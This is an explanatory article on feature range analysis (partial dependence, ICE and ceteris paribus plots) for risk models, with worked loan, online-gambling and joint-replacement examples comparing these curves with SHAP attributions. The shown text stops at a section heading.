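# Feature range analysis: how a risk model's prediction changes across the values of an input

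## Following a prediction across the range of one input

Feature range analysis shows how a risk model's prediction changes as one input varies. An analyst takes one person's data, replaces a single input (such as age or the ratio of debt to income) with a series of other values, keeps every other input the same, and records the predicted risk each time. The results form a curve. Hospitals, lenders, courts and gambling companies use risk models, and many of these models are too large to read directly, so people examine them this way.

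"Feature range analysis" is only a descriptive name. No founding paper defines it, and the procedure has half a dozen established names, listed below.

### Risk models, log-odds and AUC

A risk model is a function that takes facts about a person or case, called inputs or features, and returns the probability of a bad outcome, such as a loan default or a death in hospital. A learning algorithm fits the function to past cases with known outcomes, and the function then gives probabilities for new ones. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether heart disease is present, using a small dataset of 270 patients with 13 features each, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a stress test.

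Sometimes the fitted function can be written on one line. Often it is something like a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs. A forest of a few hundred trees has an exact formula, but nobody can tell from reading it how the predicted risk changes as age increases.

Many risk models add up their terms as log-odds instead of probabilities. For a probability p,

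log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A risk of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 0.10 has log-odds of about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add terms of any size and the probability still stays between 0 and 1. But the same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting risk. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 0.10 to 0.23 and a risk of 0.50 to 0.73.

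The usual score for such a model is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" (a different kind of curve from the ones discussed here). It is the chance that the model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### The sweep

The core operation is the sweep. For one person and one numerical input it goes as follows, in the version that the textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* sets out:

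1. Choose a grid of values, typically in equal steps from the lowest to the highest value of the input in the data.
2. Copy the person's record and write the first grid value into the chosen input. Change nothing else.
3. Run the model on the altered record and note the prediction.
4. Do the same for every other grid value, join the predictions into a line, and mark the person's real value with a dot.

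If the input is a category, such as type of employment, the grid is the list of categories and the plot is a bar chart.

Write f for the model, z for the value put into the swept input, and cᵢ for all the other inputs of person i. The individual curve of person i is

hᵢ(z) = f(z, cᵢ)

and the average curve over n people is the mean of their individual curves:

g(z) = (1/n) · [ h₁(z) + h₂(z) + … + hₙ(z) ]

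Each point on the average curve shows what the mean prediction would be if everyone in the data had the value z for this input and kept their actual values for all the others.

All of this can be done by running the model many times, without knowing how it works inside. With k grid values and n people, one average curve takes k × n predictions, so 100 grid values and 400,000 people require 40 million. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *Woodelf++*, note that the widely used software library scikit-learn still uses this brute-force method. Their algorithm uses the structure of tree-based models to compute average curves up to five orders of magnitude faster on a data set of 400,000 rows.

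### The established names

*Ceteris Paribus Plots* comes closest to the phrase "feature range analysis" when it describes a plot of "how the prediction changes across the range of the feature". The names in common use are these:

- **Partial dependence plot (PDP).** This is the average curve. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it, in a paper mostly about something else (gradient boosting, a way of building a model from many small trees).
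- **Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot.** This shows the individual curves, usually all of them at once. The name comes from Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Friedman had already suggested drawing a few individual curves, for randomly chosen cases, as a check on the average.
- **Ceteris paribus plot, or what-if analysis.** This is the individual curve of a single person; the Latin means "other things equal". The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) treats an ICE plot as a collection of ceteris paribus plots, which is right, and gives some idea of how much the vocabulary overlaps.
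- **Accumulated local effects (ALE) plot.** Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed this curve, which adds up small changes in prediction, each measured only on people whose input already lies near that value. It has the same purpose as the average curve but avoids sweeping anyone across the whole range.
- **Feature risk curve.** Dragicevic, Percy and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Risk Profile of Gambling Behaviour through Machine Learning Predictive Modelling*, gave this name to a sweep in 100 percentile steps that plots the median prediction where Friedman plots the mean.

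"Feature effects" is a common umbrella term for ICE, PDP and ALE. Plotting a family of curves is older than any of these names. Apley traces relatives of the ICE plot to the early 1990s. Apley also warns about the term "marginal plot", which some software uses for the partial dependence plot and some authors use for a different curve.

### A toy loan model

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs. One is the applicant's debt ratio x, which runs evenly from 0 to 1. The other is employment: half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, whatever their debt ratio. The model's predicted risk of default is

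- 0.10 + 0.10x for the salaried,
- 0.10 + 0.50x for the self-employed.

When we vary the debt ratio, all salaried applicants share one individual curve and all self-employed applicants share another. The average curve is halfway between the two, at 0.10 + 0.30x.

| Debt ratio x | Salaried | Self-employed | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
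| 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Suppose a self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 1 wants to know how cutting it to 0.5 would change the prediction. The applicant's own curve drops from 0.60 to 0.35, a fall of 0.25. The average curve drops from 0.40 to 0.25, a fall of only 0.15. A salaried applicant's prediction would fall by 0.05, so although the average curve is correct as an average, its fall of 0.15 doesn't apply to any applicant.

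The gap comes from an interaction, which means that the effect of one input on the prediction depends on the value of another. Here the effect of debt depends on employment. A model without interactions is additive, so its output is a sum of separate functions of single inputs. If z is the swept input and c stands for the other inputs, then f(z, c) = a(z) + b(c). Any two individual curves therefore differ by a constant, and the average curve has the same shape as each of them.

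In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman explains that the average curve fully describes an input's role in the model if the input's contribution is additive or multiplies everything else (in which case the individual curves share one shape and differ only in how far it is stretched). The further a model is from both cases, the less the average conveys. Friedman's model of income, fitted to 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, did about as well without interactions as with them, so Friedman could use an additive version that the average curves described fully. In a model of titanium in 13,317 garnets, gallium hardly affected the prediction when zirconium was at its lowest, but mattered more as zirconium rose. To show that, Friedman had to vary the two inputs together and plot a surface.

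If a model adds up its terms in log-odds, its individual curves are parallel in log-odds but generally not in probability. The earlier step of 1 in log-odds, for example, raises one person's risk by 0.13 and another's by 0.23, with no interaction in log-odds. Curves that fan out on a probability plot are therefore weak evidence of an interaction unless they also fan out in log-odds. The loan model's curves do fan out in log-odds. As x goes from 0 to 1, the log-odds rise by 0.81 for the salaried and by 2.60 for the self-employed.

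*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out that individual curves can reveal variation that the average has cancelled out, but they don't show what kind of structure produced it. The loan model has only two inputs, so the variation must come from an interaction with employment. In a model with forty inputs, identifying the interacting input requires a separate analysis.

### How much an input contributed, and what would happen at other values

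Attribution, the more familiar way to explain a risk prediction, gives a single number for how much one input contributed to one prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. An attribution method might assign 2 percentage points of the difference to age, 4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication, for a total of 5. The most widely used method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

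SHAP explains why a patient's predicted risk differs from the average, while a sweep shows what the model would return if an input had another value. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to show how much an input such as blood pressure matters. Padmanabhan and colleagues distinguish them and advise against using SHAP to show the general relationship between an input and predicted risk.

In the loan model, an input's Shapley value and a sweep across its range can give very different results. A self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 has a predicted risk of 0.35, against a mean of 0.25 over all applicants. The Shapley value of the debt ratio is zero because 0.5 is the average ratio, so revealing it doesn't change the expected prediction, whether employment is revealed before or after. Employment gets the whole difference of 0.10. These values explain why this applicant differs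 from the average. But varying the same applicant's debt ratio across its range moves the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.60, so debt still matters a lot for this person even though its Shapley value is zero.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The paper proves that this inference does not hold in general. Its theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and in an additive model each input's attribution depends only on that input's own term. For model classes about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user who sees only such attributions cannot be sure of doing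 better than random guessing at whether raising an input raises or lowers the prediction.

This is because these attributions compare a person with a baseline, often the whole training population, so they depend on the model's predictions for inputs far from that person's. A flexible model's predictions can bend up or down near the person's inputs without changing the attribution, if changes elsewhere offset this.

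This is a worst-case result about a class of models, and it has exceptions. For a linear model, the attributions do give the right direction. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then querying the model many times, which is what a sweep does for one input.

### What the curve describes

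Two inputs are correlated when the value of one helps predict the other, as a flat's floor area helps predict its number of rooms. A sweep that changes one input and holds the other fixed can then produce combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as a tiny flat with nine rooms, and the model's predictions for them may mean little. The loan model avoids this problem only because its two inputs are independent by construction.

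Every curve is an exact description of the model, since each point on an individual curve is the model's output for that altered record, but it is only indirect evidence about the world. Whether real outcomes follow the same pattern depends first on whether the model has learned anything true. Even a model with an AUC near 0.5 can produce convincing curves.

Goldstein and colleagues distinguish two ways to interpret individual curves that are not parallel. If the fitted model will be used for prediction, its interactions matter whether or not they are real, because they affect what it predicts. If the question is whether the interaction exists in the process that generated the data, a test is needed. They propose a line-up test, which involves simulating 19 data sets with no interaction between the swept input and the other inputs, fitting the same kind of model to each, and hiding the real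 plot among the 19 simulated ones. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence against additivity at the 5% level.

A model that accurately predicts who defaults can still be wrong about what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* uses a model of lung cancer survival. Varying the treatment input shows how the model's output would change, but predicting how the patient's survival would change requires a causal model. Similarly, the self-employed applicant might halve the debt by selling the van the business depends on. The lender's prediction would fall by 0.25, as the curve shows, but the real chance of default could easily go up.

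## Gambling harm: risk curves with bands for an online betting model

Online gambling companies record every bet, deposit and withdrawal, and many run risk models on these records to find customers who may be coming to harm. In *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) count at least 40 academic studies of such models and cite a review that found 11 commercial ones. Dragicevic and colleagues drew their feature risk curves for a commercial model to check that it had picked up real signs of harm and not a quirk of the data. They also hoped the curves would help people write advice for players.

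### The model and its data

The model came from BetBuddy, a subsidiary of the gambling software company Playtech, and covered customers of a British bingo and slots site. Its 41 inputs described how each customer played, deposited, withdrew and set limits. It predicted "serious self-exclusion", which means that a customer formally asked the site to lock them out for six months or more.

Self-exclusion is a rough substitute for harm, which the site's records don't contain. Ghaharian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the risk curves, point out that few gamblers use tools like self-exclusion, and researchers disagree about whether those who do are the ones who most need them. The records also lack customers' income and debts, so two customers with identical records can be in very different amounts of trouble.

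The training data contained 891 serious self-excluders and 3,564 other players. To even up the groups, the team added synthetic self-excluders until there were 3,564 of those too, so three out of every four self-excluders in the training data never existed. They used a standard method called SMOTE, whose history Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, survey. SMOTE takes a real case x, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ in the same group, and puts a new case at a random point on the line between them:

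x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

For example, a self-excluder who does 20% of their gambling at night and another who does 40% might produce a synthetic self-excluder who does 31%, with the other inputs blended in the same proportion.

The team then fitted a random forest of 100 trees. It was 92% accurate in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after fitting it to the rest. Accuracy fell to 76% on data from outside the training period, which the team considers the fairer guide to how the model would perform in use.

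Part of that gap may come from changes in how people gamble over time. Leakage could also contribute. If an analyst creates the synthetic cases before splitting the data, a synthetic case in the training set may be a blend of two real ones, one of which is in the test set. This makes the test too easy. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this mistake occurs in 37% of applications of SMOTE. Dragicevic and colleagues don't say whether they created the synthetic cases before or after splitting the data.

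It is hard to tell whether 76% is good. Ghaharian and colleagues list marketing claims of over 80%, 87% and over 90% for other gambling models, and explain that the figures aren't comparable because the definitions of risk, the samples and the tests differ. Even a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate if 10% of customers have a problem.

### Building a feature risk curve

The team applies the usual sweep to all available players at once. The grid steps through the percentiles of the chosen input, from the 1st (the value that 1% of players fall below) to the 100th (the highest value in the data). The main line of the plot shows the median prediction at each step. A narrow band around it covers the 40th to the 60th percentile of the players' predictions, and a wide band covers the 25th to the 75th.

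Using the median instead of the mean matters when an input affects only some people. Suppose 100 players all have a predicted risk of 0.30, and a higher value of the input raises 30 of them to 0.60. The mean rises to 0.39, but the median stays at 0.30, so the main line is flat. The upper edge of the wide band rises to 0.60, so it is useful to look at the bands as well as the line.

The percentile steps also affect what the curve shows. *iPDP* (2023), a paper on average curves for models that change over time, notes that an analyst can space the steps evenly or let them follow the distribution of the input. For example, about half the players never had a deposit declined by the payment provider, so around 50 of the 100 percentile steps set the share of declined deposits to zero. The 5% of players with the highest shares range from roughly 35–40% upwards, and only about five steps cover them.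 If the highest share is 100%, even steps of one percentage point would put about 60 of the 100 steps in that range.

Percentile steps concentrate on values that many players have, where the model has more evidence. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier recommendation to use them. However, they make the line coarse at the extremes. Since the horizontal axis still shows the input's actual values, a long stretch of the curve may apply to very few people. Dragicevic and colleagues mark the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles with vertical lines so that readers can see this.

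### Night play and declined deposits

Dragicevic and colleagues published two curves, one of which is for the share of playing time between midnight and 8am over the previous 90 days. The industry generally treats night play as a warning sign, and the consultancy PwC, using logistic regression, concluded in a 2017 report that problem gamblers were more likely to bet late at night. The forest's curve partly supports this. The median prediction rises as night play goes from none to some, peaks when night play makes up 38–68% of the total, then falls. At 94% and above, it is about 3 percentage points below the peak and lower than for people who play only in the daytime.

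The other curve is for declined deposits, which many in the industry take as a clear sign that someone is losing control of their spending. The median prediction rises by only 1 to 1.5 points once the payment provider declines more than about 18% of attempts. It then levels off, and if anything drops a little for players with the most declines.

A ranking of inputs by importance would not have shown most of these results. Declined deposits came 12th in the forest's ranking, but that doesn't show whether more of them raises or lowers the predicted risk, and a ranking couldn't have shown the reversal in night play either. The ranking does help to explain why the declined-deposits curve is so flat. The forest already has inputs such as bet size, amount deposited and frequency of play, and once these are fixed, declined deposits add little. They might still be a strong warning sign for someone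 who knew nothing else about the player.

The team discussed the curves with five experts: a British academic, a Playtech compliance lead, an analytics manager at the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation, a specialist from Canada's Responsible Gambling Council, and a risk director at a large gambling operator. The experts thought the night-play curve might combine two kinds of player. Some people, such as shift workers, regularly play at night and have no problem. Others start in the evening and can't stop, so their sessions run past midnight. The experts were surprised that predicted risk rose so little with declined deposits and then stopped rising. They suggested that the most committed gamblers, some of them addicted, would never consider self-exclusion, so a model of self-exclusion can't detect them.

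That second suggestion is a useful warning about the whole model, and BetBuddy already advises operators to watch high-intensity players by other means. It is weaker as an explanation of the curve, because the drop at the top is too small to pass even the team's own test (described below). The experts saw a simplified version of the curve that concentrated on the main line, which makes it easy to find an explanation for a drop that may not be real.

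The shift-worker explanation is plausible, but these curves can't test it. Under that explanation, the effect of night play depends on how regular a person's habits are. This is an interaction, and Dragicevic and colleagues state that their curves ignore interactions. The sweep sets night play to 95% for every player, whatever their other habits, and plots one median for all of them. Some of the resulting combinations are ones no real player would have. Individual curves, or a sweep of two inputs together, would come closer to testing the explanation, and the team listed both as future work.

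### What the bands measure

Dragicevic and colleagues call a change in a curve "weakly significant" if the narrow bands at the two input values don't overlap, and "strongly significant" if the wide bands don't overlap either. The fall in night-play risk from the peak to the top end is weakly significant by this rule, but no change in the declined-deposits curve is even weakly significant.

"Significant" is misleading here because the bands show how much the players differ from one another. Suppose the players' predicted risks are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.90 at a low value of some input, and a high value raises every player's predicted risk by exactly 0.05.

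| Predicted risk | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 40th percentile | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 60th percentile | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 75th percentile | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The narrow bands, 0.42 to 0.58 and 0.47 to 0.63, overlap, so the change isn't significant under the rule, even though every player's risk has gone up. Risk would have to rise by more than 0.16 to separate the narrow bands and by more than 0.40 to separate the wide ones. More data wouldn't narrow the bands as it would a confidence interval, because the percentiles of a million players are about the same as those of a thousand.

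The rule can also fail in the other direction. If all the predictions are between 0.49 and 0.51, an increase of 0.03 separates both pairs of bands. The forest could have learned that increase from a few unusual cases, and a forest fitted to slightly different data might not show it.

The rule measures how large an input's effect is compared with the differences that the other 40 inputs produce, which is useful to know. The paper states that the interpretation of the bands is subjective. But it also compares the rule to p-values, which are about chance, and the bands don't measure chance.

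### Bands from refitted models

To judge how much of a curve is due to chance, an analyst needs to know how far it would move if the analysis were repeated. An operator who only wants to understand its existing forest can keep the model fixed and ask how the curve would change with a different sample of players. Anyone studying night play and gambling harm in general also has to ask how it would change with different training data and a new forest. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends computing the curve on several fitted models in that case. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example, predicting students' maths grades from their Portuguese grades, in which most of the uncertainty in the curve came from fitting the model.

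Chida, Hananoe and colleagues (2026), in *Hip fracture risk prediction in older adults*, drew bands of this kind. They had insurance claims and health checkups for 2,388,375 people in Japan, of whom 19,463 broke a hip. They used random survival forests, which predict risk over time. They resampled people to make 100 training sets of 50,000 records each, fitted a forest to each set, and computed each forest's average curve for each input they studied. Their plots show the mean of the 100 curves and a band that contains 95% of them. Predicted risk rose with age, and as kidney function, body mass index and levels of a liver enzyme fell.

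A narrow band means that forests fitted to different samples produce similar average curves, no matter how much individuals differ. The band may still be somewhat too narrow because the resampled training sets share many of the same people.

Nobody has published such bands for the gambling curves, and the effects are small enough that readers need them. If each of the 100 trees votes yes or no, a 3-point drop means that three trees changed their vote for a typical player, and a 1.5-point rise means that one or two did.

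Heiß and colleagues worked out where the error in an average curve comes from. At any value of the input, the expected squared difference between the estimated curve and the true one is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many refitted models. Estimation bias can arise when the analyst computes the curve on the same data that trained the model. Model variance is how much the curve changes from one refit to another, and estimation variance is how much it changes with a different sample of people. For an average curve over n people,

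estimation variance = (variance of the people's predictions at that value) / n

The gambling bands show the full differences between players. These differences also add to the uncertainty of a mean, but their variance is first divided by n. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and 7,128 records (the size of the balanced gambling data), the standard error of the mean would be about 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. If the analyst only cares about the shape of the curve and shifts every curve to the same average height, the differences add no uncertainty unless the input interacts with others.

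Refitting matters much more. In one of their simulations, with 1,250 cases and well-tuned boosted trees, model variance accounted for 0.0209 of a curve's total variance of 0.0217. For an overfitted version of the model, averaging the curves of five cross-validation models cut the variance from 0.086 to 0.046. The simulations also tested whether to compute curves on training data or on fresh data, which analysts argue about. The bias from using training data was negligible, and the larger sample usually made it the better choice, although fresh data is cleaner in theory.

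But refitting can't reveal model bias. In another simulation, two interacting inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and the curve for one of them had a mean squared error of 0.281 with a variance of only 0.011. Almost all of the error was bias, so a hundred refitted models would have produced nearly the same wrong curve.

### Balanced training data and the height of a curve

The model learned from data in which half the players were serious self-excluders, so the heights of the gambling curves reflect a population with that share and aren't real-world rates. The share was one in five in the original training data, before synthetic cases raised it to one in two. Among all customers of a mass-market site, it is presumably far lower than one in five.

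If the balancing changed only the proportions of the two groups, there is an exact correction. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the general formula. For training data split half and half, and a real rate of π, it becomes

p_real = pπ / ( pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) )

This subtracts a constant from the log-odds. If 2% of customers actually exclude themselves, a prediction of 0.50 becomes 0.020 and a prediction of 0.47 becomes 0.018. A fall of 3 percentage points on the published scale could therefore be an actual fall of about 0.2 percentage points.

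Plenty of evidence shows that balancing distorts predicted risks. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing, in *Tipping the Balance*. Balancing didn't generally improve the ranking of patients, and it made the probabilities worse. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people had. Duplicating the diabetes cases left its AUC at 0.83 but raised its mean squared error from 0.027 to 0.162. SMOTE raised the error to only 0.043.

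Liu also found that SMOTE distorted predicted risks less than some other methods did. In random forests, it increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.023 to 0.033. So in the gambling model, the choice of how many ordinary players to include may have distorted the heights of the risk curves more than the synthetic cases did. In Liu's tests, recalibrating the predictions against real cases that the model hadn't seen corrected SMOTE models, but the correction formula didn't, probably because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are.

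The direction of a curve is more reliable than its height, at least if balancing changes the scale of the predictions but not their order. Any correction that preserves this order also keeps the same player at the median, so a median curve would still peak at the same input values, and bands that didn't overlap before the correction wouldn't overlap after it. This is an advantage of Dragicevic and colleagues' choice of the median, since a curve of means doesn't have this guarantee.

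However, balancing can change more than the scale of the predictions. Chida and colleagues fitted their hip-fracture forests at four ratios of cases to controls, from 1:1 to 1:50, and expected the ratio to affect mainly the scale. But the average curves still differed between ratios after they recalibrated all the forests to the real fracture rate, although the curves' overall directions were mostly the same. The forests also ranked people differently, which a change of scale cannot cause. Among people aged 75 and over, the chance of ranking a pair of patients correctly was 0.706 at a ratio of 1:1 and 0.770 at 1:30. The bands from 100 refitted models don't include this source of error, because all 100 models for a band used the same ratio. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) cites similar results from 21 data sets, where balancing significantly changed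 the average curves.

SMOTE could have helped create the hump in the night-play curve. A synthetic self-excluder always falls between two real ones, so it can have exactly 0% or 100% night play only if both of them do. SMOTE therefore adds self-excluders mostly in the middle of the range and leaves the ordinary players at the ends unchanged. A forest fitted to these data could predict lower risk at both extremes even without any shift workers. Refitting the forest with only the 891 real self-excluders and redrawing the curve would show whether this happened.

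## Joint-replacement surgery: average curves compared with attributions

Hospitals that replace hips and knees can use a risk model to advise individual patients and to decide where they need general rules, such as treating anaemia before surgery. Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026) compared average curves with SHAP attributions for these two purposes in *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*. They fitted a random forest to records of 517,826 operations and concluded that SHAP suits individual patients while average curves suit guidelines. There is a good argument for using average curves for guidelines, but it follows mostly from what the two methods calculate, and the study's results add less to it than the number of patients suggests.

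### The two forests

The team used records of first-time total hip and knee replacements from 2019 to 2023, drawn from a surgical quality programme that collects 30-day outcomes from more than 700 hospitals. They counted a complication if a patient had any of a long list of events within 30 days, including infection, stroke, a transfusion for bleeding and an unplanned return to hospital. Complications occurred in 6.67% of patients.

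The forest had 20 inputs, including age, diabetes, blood tests, the length of the operation and ASA class (an anaesthetist's rating of general health, where 1 is healthy). Its AUC was 0.678 on the fifth of the data the team held back for testing, which means that about two times in three it ranked a patient who had a complication above a patient who didn't. Gradient boosting had a similar AUC of 0.681.

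To study interactions, the team fitted a second forest with 24 extra inputs. Each was the product of two original inputs, such as age times ASA class, after conversion to a standard scale. The AUC rose from 0.703 to 0.754 on training data but fell to 0.668 on test data. Joachim and colleagues acknowledge that this forest is overfitted and say they used it only for illustration.

### Matching directions, thresholds and Patient C

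For each input, the team checked whether the overall slope of the average curve had the same sign as the correlation between the input and its SHAP values in 5,000 test patients. The signs matched for 18 of the 20 inputs, or 97.8% when weighted by importance. The exceptions were functional status (how independently the patient lives) and whether the surgery was elective.

The team also read thresholds off the average curves. Predicted risk rose more steeply once hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, fell below about 38%. Predicted risk was fairly flat for operations of up to 120 minutes, then rose from about 45% to 58% at 240 minutes.

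Finally, the team picked three patients at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of predicted risk. Patient C, at the 90th, was a 74-year-old with insulin-dependent diabetes whose hip replacement took 163 minutes. The SHAP value for operating time was −0.0011, close to zero, although the average curve is already rising at 163 minutes. Joachim and colleagues consider this the clearest sign that average curves reveal thresholds that attributions miss.

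### Shapley values in the loan model

Whether they are right about Patient C depends on how a Shapley value works. The method reveals a person's inputs one at a time, credits each input with the change it makes to the expected prediction, and averages these credits over all possible orders. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a fast way to compute exact values for tree models.

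The toy loan model from the first section has two inputs, so there are two orders in which to reveal them. Its average prediction is 0.25, and it predicts a risk of 0.60 for a self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 1. Revealing only the applicant's debt ratio gives a prediction of 0.40, and revealing only the employment gives 0.35.

| Order | Debt adds | Employment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
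| Employment first | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Shapley value (mean) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The two values sum to 0.35, which is exactly the gap between 0.60 and 0.25.

In the first section's example, debt has an attribution of exactly 0 at a debt ratio of 0.5, although the applicant's own curve rises by 0.50 per unit of debt. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs more extreme cases, in which fixing one input determines the prediction but that input still has a Shapley value of 0.

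### How the curve and the attribution are related

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, showed that average curves and Shapley values combine the same ingredients in different ways. One can write any model as a sum of an overall level m₀, an own effect mₖ for each input k, an interaction for each pair of inputs, and so on up to an interaction of all of them. Many such sums give the same model, so Hiabu and colleagues add a condition that leaves only one. Under that condition,

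average curve of input k = m₀ + mₖ

Shapley value of input k = mₖ + ½ (its two-way interactions) + ⅓ (its three-way interactions) + …

This holds for the common version of SHAP that fills in unrevealed inputs with values from the data, whatever the person's other inputs are.

For the self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 1, debt's own effect is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 and employment's is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. These add up to 0.25 of the total 0.35, and the remaining 0.10 is the interaction. Each input gets half of the interaction, so debt gets 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 and employment gets 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, as in the table. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) argues that neither method captures the whole model, because the average curve omits interactions and the Shapley value mixes them with the inputs' own effects. It recommends estimating all the terms separately.

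The 18 matching directions are unsurprising given these formulas. Both methods include each input's own effect, taken from the same forest, so their directions differ only if interactions are strong enough to outweigh it. Two curves can both rise and still bend in different places, so matching directions don't confirm the thresholds, although Joachim and colleagues present the match as evidence that the thresholds aren't artefacts of the plots.

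The match between the two methods also doesn't show that the directions of the effects are medically right. In both, predicted risk falls with more severe diabetes and with recent weight loss of more than 10%, though such weight loss is normally a bad sign before surgery. Weight-loss data were missing for 60.7% of patients, and the team kept "missing" as its own category. Only 314 patients had recorded weight loss, yet two of the three example patients have it. The odds of that happening by chance are about one in a million, so a coding error seems more likely. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists partial dependence plots and SHAP among methods that can give weight to variables with no statistical link to the outcome, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

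### Patient C's missing curve

An own effect and an interaction can also cancel out. Hiabu and colleagues use the model

f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the own effect of x₁ is 0.4 and half of the interaction is −0.4, so the Shapley value is 0. The average curve for x₁ rises by 1 per unit. But with x₂ fixed at −0.7, the formula becomes −0.7 − 0.4x₁, so this person's own curve falls.

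Patient C could be a case like this. The operation took 163 minutes, two standard deviations above the mean of 91, and the average curve has started to rise by then, so operating time's own effect is presumably positive. For the Shapley value to be zero, interactions must offset that effect. If they are all two-way, the Shapley value includes only half of their combined effect, and the other half lowers Patient C's prediction further. The prediction at 163 minutes would then be lower than the average prediction for the same patient across everyone else's operating times. In that case, the average curve is misleading for Patient C, and the SHAP value is the better guide.

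The SHAP values may also be wrong. The three patients' operations took 75, 64 and 163 minutes, but their SHAP values for operating time are almost the same (−0.0015, −0.0018 and −0.0011). Across the 5,000 test patients, the SHAP value for operating time has an average size of 0.028 and a rank correlation of 0.84 with operating time. The values for age also look odd, because Patient A, aged 66, has +0.031 and Patient B, aged 78, has −0.064, although the correlation for age is 0.91. In the caption of the paper's figure, the +0.031 is Patient B's, so some labels are probably mixed up.

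The team marked Patient C's position on the average curve but did not draw the patient's individual curve, which would have shown what the forest predicts for this patient with a shorter operation.

### Two-input surfaces

A sweep can also change two inputs at once. For every pair of values z and w, the analyst sets the two inputs to those values for everyone in the data and averages the predictions. The result, g(z, w), is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend checking for interactions with such surfaces or with separate average curves for each level of a second input. The surfaces take a lot of computation, since a grid of 50 by 50 values requires 2,500 predictions per person. Joachim and colleagues used samples of 5,000 to 10,000 patients to limit the computation.

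A surface includes the own effects of both inputs as well as their interaction. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) contrasts it with a plot of SHAP interaction values, which isolates the interaction. Subtracting the two average curves from the surface does the same job, as Wettenstein and colleagues explain:

interaction at (z, w) = g(z, w) − g(z) − g(w) + average prediction

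For a self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 1, this is 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.10, the same interaction as before.

The surface for age and ASA class, drawn from the second forest, runs from −0.402 to −0.171 in log-odds and peaks at age 86.7 and ASA class 3. This range and peak don't establish that age and poor health compound each other, although Joachim and colleagues present them as evidence that they do. The surface would have the same range and peak without any interaction if moving from the youngest to the oldest age always added 0.150 and moving from class 2 to class 3 always added 0.081. Evidence of an interaction has to come from the subtraction, or from an age curve that is steeper in class 3 than in class 2.

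The surface probably doesn't cover the sickest patients. The team says its plots span the central 90% of each input, and 96% of patients were in class 2 or 3. So class 3 may be the peak only because class 4 isn't on the plot.

### Importance shares from product inputs

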